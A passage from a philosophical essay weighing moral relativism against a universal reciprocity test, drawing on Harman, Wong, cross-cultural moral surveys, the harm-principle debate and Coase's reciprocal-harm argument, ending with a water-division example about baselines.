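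He complains that much of the research on moral grammar tests a single principle, "Don't hurt people", often with trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. Even this principle depends on group membership, since people at war commonly consider it good to kill an enemy. In the formula's terms, they have removed the enemy from the list of parties, or at least from the list of those entitled to their lives.

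Mahlmann could reply that war distorts people's judgement. He distinguishes people's moral competence from their performance, and says self-interest or passion can disrupt moral judgement as loud techno music can disrupt someone doing mathematics. He therefore recommends studying moral competence through considered judgements about cases with little political charge, and calls the study of opinions on abortion a "methodological nonstarter" for this purpose.

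The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. Researchers can tell that the music causes errors because they know the right answers to the sums. They have no agreed answers to check against in a moral dispute, so they need another reason for treating one side's judgement as distorted. Leaving out contested cases may also make people look more alike than they are. If two societies agree about party favours but disagree about parental vetoes, a study that covers only party favours will miss the disagreement.

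Jackendoff conjectures that people expect morals to be universal because of how they encounter them as children. The local morals are already in place, everyone around follows them, and children cannot change them, so children treat them as part of the world, like the local food. He thinks many adults keep something of this attitude, especially if they have seen little of other cultures. If he is right, the feeling that a rule must hold everywhere is poor evidence that it does.

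*Resource-Rational Contractualism* proposes agreement as the constant instead. It treats weighing consequences and judging acts by their kind as two ways to approximate what people would agree to, without the effort of actual negotiation. That would make agreement more basic than any list of principles. But what people agree to depends on what each can get by refusing, and Harman bases his relativism on this.

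### Minimal morality and its limits

Michael Walzer and David Wong leave more of morality to vary between cultures than Scanlon or Mahlmann do. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer recalls watching demonstrators in Prague in 1989 carrying signs with the words "Truth" and "Justice". He could join their cause at once because he understood that they wanted an end to lies, arbitrary arrests and party privileges. If they had gone on to design a health service or a school system, he would have expected them to draw on their own traditions, and he might have disagreed with them. Walzer calls the shared demands thin morality and the full code of a particular society thick morality.

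Walzer holds that morality is thick from the beginning, and that people find the thin part in moments of crisis by noticing where their thick moralities overlap. He explicitly rejects the reverse order, so his thin morality should not be read as *T*, with thick morality as what results when a society supplies the inputs. People can use the overlap to condemn a secret police force, but it contains no procedure for deciding whether parents may veto a marriage.

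Wong does explain why the overlap should exist. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that the function of morality is to help people cooperate and to help individuals order their conflicting motives. Many moralities can serve this function, so none is the single true one, but human nature limits which are adequate. One limit he proposes is that every adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, because people with strong self-interest will not keep helping those who never help them. Another is that a society must be able to justify its rules to the people who live under them without relying on falsehoods.

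If fathers in the valley choose their daughters' husbands because everyone believes that women cannot reason about such things, Wong can use his second limit to reject the custom without appealing to the town's values. He would find it harder to reject if the fathers held no false beliefs and valued family continuity above individual choice. His first limit would not help, because by reciprocity he means returning good for good, and a daughter may receive a great deal from her family and return it without having a say in whom she marries.

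### Harman's bargain

Harman bases his relativism on mutual agreement, which a defender of reciprocity might have expected to use against it. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to deal with one another. In David Hume's example, two people rowing a boat fall into a common rhythm without discussing it, because each gains by keeping to it as long as the other does.

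Harman supports this with a puzzle about ordinary morality. Most people think the duty not to harm others is much stricter than the duty to help them, even when the stakes are the same. He explains the difference as the result of bargaining between people of unequal power and wealth. Everyone can be hurt, so everyone gains from a ban on harm. The poor and weak gain most from a duty to help, while the rich and strong would do most of the helping, so the two sides settle on a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

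Suppose that in one village a ban on violence is worth 5 to a landowner and 5 to a labourer, while a duty to share food in bad years would be worth 8 to the labourer and a loss of 4 to the landowner. Both accept the ban. The landowner refuses the duty because he would get nothing in return, even though the labourer would gain more than the landowner would lose. In a second village the values are the same, but the labourers have organized and can withhold a harvest worth 6 to the landowner. He would now lose 4 by accepting the duty and 6 by refusing it, so he accepts. Both villages bargained in the same way, and in each the two sides accept the terms as an exchange, but only the second has a moral duty to share food.

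Harman does not call this universalism, although the bargaining procedure is constant, because he thinks the resulting duties apply only to people who accept the agreement. He imagines a contented employee of a criminal organization, Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting its members and despising everyone else, and who is assigned to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that the killer morally *ought not* to do it, because the killer does not share the commitments that such a duty would come from. The rest of us can still call him an enemy and stop him.

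Many people will find that hard to accept, and they don't have to accept it to explain the puzzle about harm and help. Someone who believes in natural rights can explain the asymmetry without any bargain by saying that people have a right not to be attacked but no comparable right to other people's help. But Harman's argument shows that reciprocity fits relativism as well as it fits universalism. If the only condition is that all parties accept the terms, terms that reflect unequal power can meet it.

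### Free inputs or fixed inputs

A defender of the universal test has to say whether groups may set the inputs as they like. If they may, almost any rule can pass. Let *S*(*a*) be the set of costs that an act *a* places on people who have not agreed to it, with each cost paired with the person who bears it. Let *L* be the group's list of protected pairs, which combines its choices of parties, interests and entitlements. Then

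*a* is an imposition if and only if *S*(*a*) ∩ *L* ≠ ∅

An act is an imposition if it sets back at least one interest on the list *L*. Marrying off an unwilling daughter fails the test in the valley because *L* contains the pair "daughter, choice of husband". If the marriage sets back no other protected interest, deleting that pair makes it pass. Adding an interest can make an act fail. If the town adds "neighbours, living among people of their own faith", a marriage between two willing adults of different religions becomes an imposition on their neighbours. *T* is the same throughout, but changing *L* can change the verdict on any act except those that deprive no one of anything they mind losing.

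Using the same inputs everywhere prevents this, but whoever chooses them takes a side. If only the couple count as parties, the valley's parental veto is wrong, and a villager will reasonably say that the town's view of marriage has been built into the test. If parents count too, the town's couples have reason to object instead.

Štěpán's idea of demonstrated interests uses people's conduct to determine which interests count, but it does not resolve conflicts between them. A father who has spent years guarding his control over his daughter's marriage has demonstrated an interest in it, and so has a daughter who resists. Štěpán's exception for interests that violate someone else's property does not determine which of them should prevail. Harman accepts that inputs vary and gives up universality. Jackendoff has less need to make that choice because he is describing how people judge. When he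 turns to what the law should do, he says that even an appeal to science presupposes some goal for society, and he leaves open whose interests the system should serve.

Contractualism's verdicts also depend on which version is chosen. Suikkanen argues that for every plausible ethical view, some version of contractualism gives the same verdicts. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, illustrates this by comparing his view with Gerald Gaus's. Gaus requires that every citizen have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a principle to having none at all. A single person who thinks the poor undeserving can then prevent a duty to help them from being justified. Scanlon instead requires everyone to weigh the reasons of people who need help, whether or not they care about those people. He concedes that this starting point is "in a broad sense a moral view".

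Critics have asked Scanlon what happens if another community reasons from a different starting point. Kashmiri discusses an example in which one community reasons about "reasons" and another about "schmeasons". Scanlon replies that one of them may discover on reflection that its starting point was mistaken. If both could reflect equally well and still disagree, he would accept that there is no fact of the matter about the disputed claims. So he does not promise a verdict in every case.

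None of these tests is both neutral between societies and able to decide every dispute. Scanlon, Wong and Mahlmann give up some neutrality by fixing certain inputs and defending them. This seems the better choice, because a test that let each society set all the inputs could not even condemn forced marriage. A test could fix only that both spouses are parties and that each may refuse, and let societies decide how much say the parents have. Forced marriage would then be wrong everywhere, and the town and the valley could keep their different customs. A father who believes that his daughters are his to give away would object that this minimum is not neutral. He would be right, so its defenders would have to argue against his belief about daughters.

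## What cross-cultural studies find

Fixing some inputs everywhere would be easier to defend if people everywhere already accepted them. Researchers have looked for such agreement by reading ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living in a society, and by asking people in many countries the same questions. Most of their results concern descriptive relativism, but they also matter to the reciprocity test, which would fit ordinary moral judgement badly if people often approved of impositions or condemned acts that impose on nobody.

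### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from cooperation problems in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. They predicted that people in every society would consider all seven good.

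Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They sampled 60 societies from six world regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and at least one trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year. From these records they collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read all of them, and a third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed. They found 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable.

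| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% |

The one unfavourable judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, an ethnographer found, admired open theft as a show of dominance. In seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, people approve of respecting property. Curry and colleagues explain the exception as one cooperative value overriding another. On their theory, people condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation. Because the theory includes seven kinds of cooperation, a defender can nearly always find one that explains an exception. Still, Curry and colleagues found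 no society that disapproved of any of the seven on balance, and they had chosen the sample partly to give such societies a chance to turn up.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions let readers count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. An ethnographer's use of such a phrase may reflect her own vocabulary more than the villagers' judgements. The low figure for dividing resources, by contrast, understates support for it. Readers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and a society may value such divisions even if its ethnographers never mentioned one. In general, the more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven values the readers found there.

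The readers' list of reciprocal acts includes returning a favour, paying a debt and fulfilling a contract, but also forgiving people who apologize and seeking revenge for an injury. Revenge does not meet the exchange condition, but it may account for much of the approval. Earlier surveys cited by Curry and colleagues found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge, and that 90 of 168 consider vengeance by a kin group legitimate. The published counts do not separate revenge from the return of favours, though the discussion describes positive reciprocity as relatively rare. The figure of 72 per cent therefore shows that people in many societies approve of some kind of reciprocity, but not how many of them would accept the exchange condition.

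About as many societies approve of group loyalty, and more than half approve of deference to elders and chiefs. Curry and colleagues suggest that deference could explain why people in traditional societies condemn couples who elope when their elders have arranged other marriages, and why some people consider it honourable to punish them. The same survey therefore supports the valley's parental veto in much the same way as it supports reciprocity. Anyone who cites it to show that reciprocity is a valid standard has to accept obedience to chiefs on the same grounds, or find some other reason to prefer reciprocity. (A norm does not become valid by being popular in any case, as Hogan's example of Nazi propaganda showed.)

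Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled lists of words for each value, such as "iou" and "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and used a computer program to count how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive labels as about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions and between ways of making a living, such as herding and farming. The program detected reciprocity in 74 per cent of the societies. Alfano and colleagues call the results "evidence for moral universalism", but the results concern what people believe, so in the terms used here they are evidence against a strong form of descriptive relativism.

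The word counts are weak evidence even of what people believe. A program that counts words can't distinguish praise from blame, so it gives the same score to "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad". Alfano and colleagues checked the program against the earlier readers' work and found that it was right about 80 per cent of the time. But only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs in the check contained a judgement about family, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The actual program found 110 of the 138 but also flagged 469 paragraphs that contained no such judgement. It detected fairness in 58 per cent of the original societies, while the human readers had found it in 15 per cent. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar mistakes on the new societies, so the true frequencies there should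 also be similar to those in the original societies. This is plausible, and they recommend having people read the new material to check it.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues quote are more informative than the counts. One ethnographer reports that the Bedouin regard stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of. Another writes that the Pashtun encourage their children to steal and see success as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between values. This interpretation fits the thefts better than it fits the !Kung, who seem not to share the ideal of the brave fighter. A cattle raid could pass a reciprocity test only if the raiders discounted the enemy's interests, as people at war commonly do.

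### Shared values in different relationships

The survey's readers counted a society as respecting property if its members refrained from stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied a good deal in who could own things and in what they could own, which included land, movable goods and other people. Slave owners may respect one another's property, so a society could count as approving of property while treating some of its people as property, and the percentages would not show this.

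The readers did not measure how people ranked the values, but their impression was that rankings varied. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others, and keeping the peace sometimes seemed to take priority over the duty of revenge. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, Wong points out that such disagreements also occur within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that in a conflict a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has one correct solution.

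The psychologist Tage Rai and the anthropologist Alan Fiske offer an explanation of how shared values can lead to such different rules. In *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (2011), they propose four moral motives, each of which belongs to a type of relationship:

- *Unity* is the motive to care for members of one's group and share with them without keeping accounts.
- *Hierarchy* is the motive to defer to superiors, who in turn owe their subordinates guidance and protection.
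- *Equality* is the motive to return like for like and keep things even.
- *Proportionality* is the motive to match rewards to contributions.

Rai and Fiske think that people everywhere have all four motives but that cultures apply them to different relationships. For example, a dinner guest who hands his host money insults her, but a restaurant customer who leaves without paying cheats the owner. Their theory is built on existing research rather than a new survey, so it doesn't show how often societies differ in this way.

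It helps make sense of two accounts of the Navajo that Alfano and colleagues quote. One ethnographer says that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid, and that outside the close family the rule is quid pro quo. Another says that they regard help as free and treat any later return as a fresh act of good will. A man this second ethnographer had helped thanked him and added that he could do it again some day. The two ethnographers may disagree, or they may have seen different relationships, one governed by equality and the other by unity.

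If Rai and Fiske are right, exchange is central to equality and proportionality but not to unity or hierarchy. A grandmother who raises an orphaned grandchild would probably find it strange to be asked whether the terms were acceptable to both parties. Defenders of the reciprocity test could add the type of relationship to its inputs, but societies would then have another input to disagree about. They could instead insist that people ought to judge every relationship as an exchange, but surveys of existing attitudes can't establish that.

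People can also agree that a dealing should be fair and still disagree about what is fair. In another comment on the survey, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then chose how to split the earnings. Players who had done more work considered a three-to-one split fairer than an equal one, and those who had done less thought the opposite. Each group preferred the rule that paid it more, so such a dispute doesn't require a cultural difference.

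Some widely shared moral tendencies would be a problem for a universal test. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that people in five small-scale societies and two large ones condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if an authority figure had approved of it. Most universalists would say that a beating is no less wrong because it happened in another country, so they have to treat this tendency as a mistake.

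### Dilemmas in which somebody must die

The study with the most participants, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), used a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and asked which group the car should spare. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save in a self-driving car accident* reports 2.3 million participants and says the analysis covered the 130 countries with at least 100 responses.

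Those countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. People generally preferred to save more lives over fewer, humans over pets and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. The preference for people crossing legally over people crossing illegally was about equally strong in all three. Participants had chosen to visit the website, and most of them were young, educated men, so the results may not represent their countries well. People may also click on choices that they would not defend in an argument with a neighbour.

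These dilemmas provide little evidence about the reciprocity test because either choice kills somebody who has not agreed to die. Both choices fail a test based only on whether an act is an imposition, and such a test cannot rank them. The preference for sparing those who cross legally is perhaps the most relevant result. A defender of reciprocity could say that pedestrians who ignore a rule that others keep have a weaker claim to its protection. But people who respect the law would make the same choice, so the preference could have either explanation.

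For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three versions of the trolley problem. Participants in every country were most willing to divert a trolley from five people towards one and least willing to push someone in front of it. Although countries shared this ranking, they differed considerably in how many people accepted each sacrifice. Acceptance was lower where people find it hard to leave existing relationships and form new ones, perhaps because someone who refuses to sacrifice a person looks like a more trustworthy friend.

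### Whether intentions matter

A test based only on what an act imposes on others and whether they consent treats deliberate and accidental harm alike. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked whether people do the same. They told stories about theft, poisoning, physical harm and forbidden food to people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Africa and the Shuar of South America. Participants rated how bad each act was and whether the person should be punished. In most places, they judged deliberate acts more harshly than accidents, but the size of the difference varied widely. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, participants rated deliberate and accidental acts about the same.

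The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the Yasawans' answers reveal much about their morality. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a post on the website Cognition and Culture, he notes that they gave almost every act the same mild rating, near the middle of the scale. They may have thought pointing to the middle was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story was also between strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Other research had found that villagers there consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from each other.

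Barrett replied that much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, but he thought the data worth publishing because others could try to explain them later. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how he could then be confident that moral judgements themselves varied, which seems a fair question. The study shows that people in the ten societies answered differently and gives some reason to suspect that their moral views differ too, but it does not show that any society ignores intentions in general. Judgement that considers people's reasons, which psychologists call *mind-minded*, depends on context even in a single place, and *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some cases by actions and outcomes alone.

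Research in Madagascar suggests how a society can understand intentions yet sometimes set them aside. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. The punishment falls on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongdoing, even for incest. They seem to treat whom to blame and what has to be put right as separate questions.

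A reciprocity test could accommodate this by separating badness from blame, as Jump does. It could require people everywhere to make up for the losses they cause and let each society decide how severely to punish accidents. But the couple in Madagascar owe their neighbours a remedy only if their relationship endangers the village. Someone who doesn't believe it does will see no loss to make up for, even though both sides agree that people should repair the losses they cause.

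### Wrongs without victims

The strongest evidence against a test of imposition would be that people condemn acts that harm nobody. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias looked for such condemnation by interviewing 360 adults and children, from richer and poorer backgrounds, in two Brazilian cities and in Philadelphia. They asked them about stories. In one, a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether somebody should stop or punish it, and whether it would be acceptable in a country where people did it all the time.

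Students at elite universities mostly saw these acts as breaches of convention or matters of taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, saw them as moral wrongs. Among those who did, being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than believing it hurt someone. Judgments therefore differed partly by class and education within each country, which a comparison of national averages would have missed.

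Smith and Kurzban's example of kidney sales is even harder to reconcile with reciprocity, because it involves an exchange. Many people think it wrong to sell a kidney, even though the seller and the buyer may both want the sale. Smith and Kurzban argue that worries about pressure on sellers do not fully explain this view, and that it rests on a belief that the body is sacred. An informed and willing seller with a warranty from the surgeon would seem to meet all three of Štěpán's main criteria. A defender of the test can answer, perhaps rightly, that the sale is permissible and its opponents are wrong, but would then be using the test to correct people's morality rather than describe it.

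Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray deny that people see such acts as harmless. Their theory of dyadic morality, set out in full in 2018, holds that people judge acts against a mental template of two parties. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* quotes one version of the template as "an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient", where the patient is whoever suffers the damage. The more an act seems to fit the template, the more immoral people consider it. Their judgment depends on the harm they perceive, regardless of what the experimenter wrote into the story. Someone who believes that disrespect for the flag weakens the country does not regard how the woman cleans her bathroom as a private matter, and some of Haidt's participants did name victims.

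These perceptions may instead come after the condemnation. People already disgusted by an act may look for a victim to justify what they feel, which is how Haidt thinks much moral reasoning works. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tried to answer this objection in 2014 by showing that people who had to respond quickly saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs than people who had time to think. This suggests that slow rationalization does not produce the victims, but a quick perception of harm could still follow an even quicker judgement that the act is wrong. Schein and Gray accept that perceived harm and condemnation influence each other, and call the move from wrongness to harm "dyadic completion". This makes their theory more realistic but harder to test, since both sides expect perceived harm and condemnation to be correlated.

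Several later studies address the dispute but do not settle it. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* (2017) asked people how harmful, impure and wrong various acts were. Ratings of harm predicted wrongness about equally well for acts people did to themselves and to others, as dyadic morality would suggest. Ratings of impurity also predicted wrongness, and more strongly for acts people did to themselves. Ratings of impurity therefore seem to reflect something that ratings of harm do not. *MJAC* objects that a fixed template fits poorly with research showing that people classify things differently in different contexts.

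A paper from November 2025, *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, uses examples from public health to defend the importance of harm in moral judgment. People long considered smoking a personal choice, and it became a moral issue only when they learned that second-hand smoke harms children. This order of events suggests that perceived harm led to condemnation. The paper's example of masturbation is less persuasive. A nineteenth-century health guide quotes Adam Clarke as calling the habit more disastrous than plague, war or smallpox, but it seems at least as likely that he disapproved of it first and claimed it was harmful afterwards. In disputes over vaccination, one side cites the harm of measles and the other a supposed link with autism, and their common concern about harm has not brought them closer to agreement.

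People also accept many acts that hurt someone. Bloom, commenting on Curry and colleagues' survey, suggests that an unprovoked punch in the face would be a serious offence in any community. Curry and colleagues reply that this depends on the setting, because people approve of harm in self-defence or as punishment. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021) supports their reply by comparing unjust killings and stabbings with ones that were not unjust, including stabbings carried out as a ritual or punishment. Whether an act seemed unjust predicted whether people thought it objectively wrong, but the pain and loss of well-being it caused did not. This favours a test of imposition over one of harm alone, provided the imposition test uses a normative baseline.

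*Purity* is the usual name for concerns about sex, food, the body and the sacred, which seem to vary especially widely across cultures. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, reports on a survey of 3,902 people in 19 nations in which purity was the moral concern most closely tied to cultural variation. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* offers an explanation that still involves harm. A small child can understand that biting her sister is wrong because her sister cries, but to understand why eating pork is wrong, she must first learn a worldview in which it does some kind of damage. The paper calls such damage "higher-order harm".

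If this is right, people in different societies may share a concern about harm and still disagree about which acts are harmful, because they disagree about God, the nation or the body. In the reciprocity test, the same disagreement arises over which interests to protect. Štěpán's first account defines imposition by what people perceive and want redress for, so the woman with the flag has imposed on any neighbour who feels that she has injured the nation. His criteria would probably let her clean her bathroom with it, but only because they do not protect the neighbour's interest in the flag.

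## Whether the test assumes contested values

A neighbour who feels injured by the treatment of the flag could fairly ask who decided that this interest deserves no protection. The hidden-values objection is the general form of this challenge, that a supposedly neutral test gets its verdicts from contested values built into its inputs. One can test an input for this by changing it while keeping the facts of the case the same. If the verdict changes, whoever set the input has decided the case and owes the losing side a reason.

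Legal philosophers have argued about the same problem in the harm principle for decades, and most of what they found applies to reciprocity too.

### When every side claims harm

Mill's harm principle had a clear use in the 1960s. When the judge Patrick Devlin argued that homosexuality and prostitution should remain crimes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart revived the principle against him. Under it, anyone who wanted a ban had to show that the act hurt somebody, not just call it immoral.

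By the end of the twentieth century, supporters of bans had learned to argue in terms of harm. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, gives many American examples. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut their liquor stores and bars, and the mayor defended the votes by citing home values, children and the elderly. San Francisco and New York had moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s because of AIDS. The law professor Catharine MacKinnon proposed measures against pornography because she believed it harmed women. Opponents of drug laws, who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, now stressed the damage the war on drugs was doing. Once everyone could point to a nontrivial harm, the dispute was about which harms were worse, and Mill's principle provides no way to decide that.

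Better evidence might rule out some of these claims. When Judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance that MacKinnon had proposed, he remarked that studies of pornography's effects conflict and are hard to interpret. Harcourt doubts that evidence will be enough, since most human activities do some harm to someone. He argues that the principle's defenders had always limited it by relying on a further value. For Mill this was human self-development, for Hart the prevention of suffering, and for Joel Feinberg respect for persons and the consistent treatment of similar cases. Mill's version still permitted a surprising amount of control, since he thought a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they showed they could support a family.

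The history alone does not prove that Mill's harm principle is empty, because campaigners can misuse a good idea. The principle's dependence on further values is more damaging, because someone who accepted everything Mill wrote about harm but did not share his ideal of self-development could have drawn the limits of the law quite differently.

### Offence, a sacred spring and a dying festival

Suppose people in a village make three complaints. A resident is disgusted that his neighbours drink alcohol at home. Pilgrims are upset that a tourist bathed in their sacred spring, because they believe this polluted the water, though it is as clean as before. The elders are sad that young people no longer hold the winter festival, which will soon die out. In which of these cases, if any, has someone imposed on someone else?

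If harm is the frustration of a desire, all three complaints succeed. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* compares classical utilitarians, who care about what people experience, with preference utilitarians, who care about whether people get what they want. On both views, a religious person who is offended by what others do in private has been harmed. The views differ on whether people are harmed when a desire goes unfulfilled without their knowing, so even the broadest definition of harm leaves a choice between them. If the pilgrims never learn about the tourist, a classical utilitarian sees no harm to them, but a preference utilitarian such as the philosopher R. M. Hare may still see one.

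Feinberg's definition is much narrower. In *Harm to Others* (1984), as Harcourt quotes him, harm is a setback to someone's interest that results from morally indefensible conduct and violates that person's right. If the drinkers and the young people set back other villagers' interests at all, they did so without violating anyone's rights. Whether the tourist harmed the pilgrims depends on whether they had a right to decide who enters the water.

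These answers are sensible, but they come from beliefs about rights. Feinberg acknowledged this, writing that harm has "hidden normative dimensions" and that legislators must supply further criteria because the principle is otherwise a "mere empty receptacle". This is only a small problem for him, because he is asking which wrongs the state may punish and can take a view about what is wrong from elsewhere. A universal test of wrongness cannot do the same, because saying that an act is wrong if it wrongfully sets back an interest is almost uninformative.

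Feinberg also conceded that one of his definitions in this area was, strictly speaking, circular, since a person would probably have to know already what it is to have an interest in something to understand it. This kind of circularity is usually harmless, because most people can use the word "interest" well enough without a definition. They need one only when they disagree about whether something like the purity of a spring counts as an interest.

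The philosopher Joseph Raz went further than Feinberg and held that people harm others whenever they deny them what they are owed, even if this leaves them no worse off than before. This allowed him to reconcile the harm principle with a state that steers citizens towards good lives, which Mill's followers usually oppose. If the government owes people a range of valuable options, it harms them by failing to provide those options and prevents harm by providing them.

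Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, shows how easily others can use this argument. A medieval ruler could say that the government has a duty to protect people's interest in salvation, that neglecting this duty harms them, and that inquisitions therefore prevent harm. Tahzib suggests counting only theories with some minimal plausibility, which would exclude the ruler's, but an inquisitor would disagree about what is plausible. He could also use the reciprocity test, arguing that a heretic who leads his neighbours towards hell puts them at terrible risk without their informed consent. Neighbours who shared the inquisitor's beliefs would demand punishment, and Štěpán's perception-based account counts that demand as a sign of imposition.

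### Property that violates other property

Štěpán hopes to avoid choosing among interests by protecting any interest people have demonstrated, unless it violates another's property. An advantage of this rule is that the pilgrims' interest in the spring counts because they have cleaned and guarded it for generations, whereas a theory that recognized only physical damage would ignore that interest.

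But the rule uses the word "property" to explain which interests are property. Written out, it is

*i* is valid property if and only if someone has demonstrated *i*, and *i* does not violate anyone else's valid property.

A definition can refer to the thing it defines and still work. For example, a person's descendants are their children and their children's descendants, and this definition works because it starts from the children. Štěpán's rule has no such starting point. Suppose a tanner has built a workshop above the spring and discharges his waste into the water. He has invested in his business and the pilgrims have invested in their shrine, but the two uses can't continue together.

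If the pilgrims' interest in clean water is valid, then the tanner's interest violates valid property and is invalid, which is consistent with the pilgrims' being valid. If the tanner's interest is valid instead, the same reasoning makes the pilgrims' invalid, which is also consistent. The rule does not allow both to be valid, because each would violate the other. Nor does it allow both to be invalid, because neither would then violate any valid property, so both would qualify as valid. But it does not decide between the two remaining answers, which are the ones the tanner and the pilgrims are fighting over.

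The circle causes no trouble when a violation runs in only one direction, as with a murderer and his victim. To settle the other cases, Štěpán needs an additional rule. He could favour whoever invested first, which would help the pilgrims, whoever would lose more, which might help the tanner if he has a family to feed, or whichever claim the local community is ready to enforce. The last option would suit his view that people own only what others will help them defend, but he could then no longer use the test to criticize the community's decision. Any of these rules would break the circle, but the dispute would then be about which rule to adopt, and observing what people defend does not settle that.

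### A confectioner, a doctor and a stream

The economist Ronald Coase questioned whether we can tell who is harming whom just by seeing who does what. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) discusses an English case in which a confectioner had used noisy machinery for many years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the shared wall. The doctor sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that stopping the machinery harmed the confectioner, just as the noise had harmed the doctor, and that there would have been no conflict if the doctor had put his room somewhere else. He called such problems reciprocal, meaning that each party's activity gets in the way of the other's, not that the parties had exchanged anything.

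Coase's argument doesn't imply that nobody is ever to blame, though people sometimes read it that way. It applies where rights are unsettled. A man who punches a stranger also loses something when the police stop him, but nobody needs to weigh his loss against the stranger's broken nose, because the stranger plainly has a right not to be punched. Coase preferred to compare the total value of what the parties could produce under each arrangement. That is also a standard, and a doctor who cared more about quiet than output might not accept it.

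Suppose a stream gives 100 units of water a day, of which Farm A takes 70 and Farm B takes 30. An AI system that controls the gates then changes the division to 55 and 45, and nobody asks either farm to agree. Nobody disputes the figures, but whether the system has imposed on Farm A depends on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Farm A's entitlement | Before, A had | After, A has |
|---|---|---|---|
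| Current use | 70 | exactly its entitlement | 15 too little |
| Equal shares | 50 | 20 too much | 5 too much |
| Shares by land, if A has three-quarters of it | 75 | 5 too little | 20 too little |

If the baseline is current use, A has lost 15 units without its consent, which is an imposition. If the baseline is equal shares, A's excess has only fallen from 20 units to 5, and Farm B had the complaint, because it was 20 units short before the change and is still 5 short. A fair-minded observer who favoured equal shares would say that the dispatcher had corrected most of a long-standing imposition and should have gone further, while someone who thought water should be divided according to land would say that the dispatcher had made an existing wrong four times as large.

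Letting the farms trade does not avoid the problem. Suppose 15 units are worth 600 pounds a season to A and 900 to B. If A owns them, B will buy them at some price between those figures, and both farms gain. If B owns them, it keeps them, because A would not pay what they are worth to B. Coase saw that the water goes to B in both cases, as long as bargaining costs nothing. But A ends up at least 600 pounds richer if it was the owner. Both outcomes are voluntary, informed and good for each party by its own standards, so both meet Štěpán's criteria. The criteria therefore don't determine who should have owned the water at the start.

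The best argument for current use is that people rely on it. Farm A may have planted an orchard because it expected 70 units, and a sudden cut could kill the trees. This is a good reason to make the change gradually or to compensate A. It is a weaker reason to treat 70 units as A's due, because doing so rewards whichever farm took more and planted sooner. And if A got its 70 units because its owner's grandfather blocked B's channel one night, few people would think that planting an orchard entitled A to keep them.

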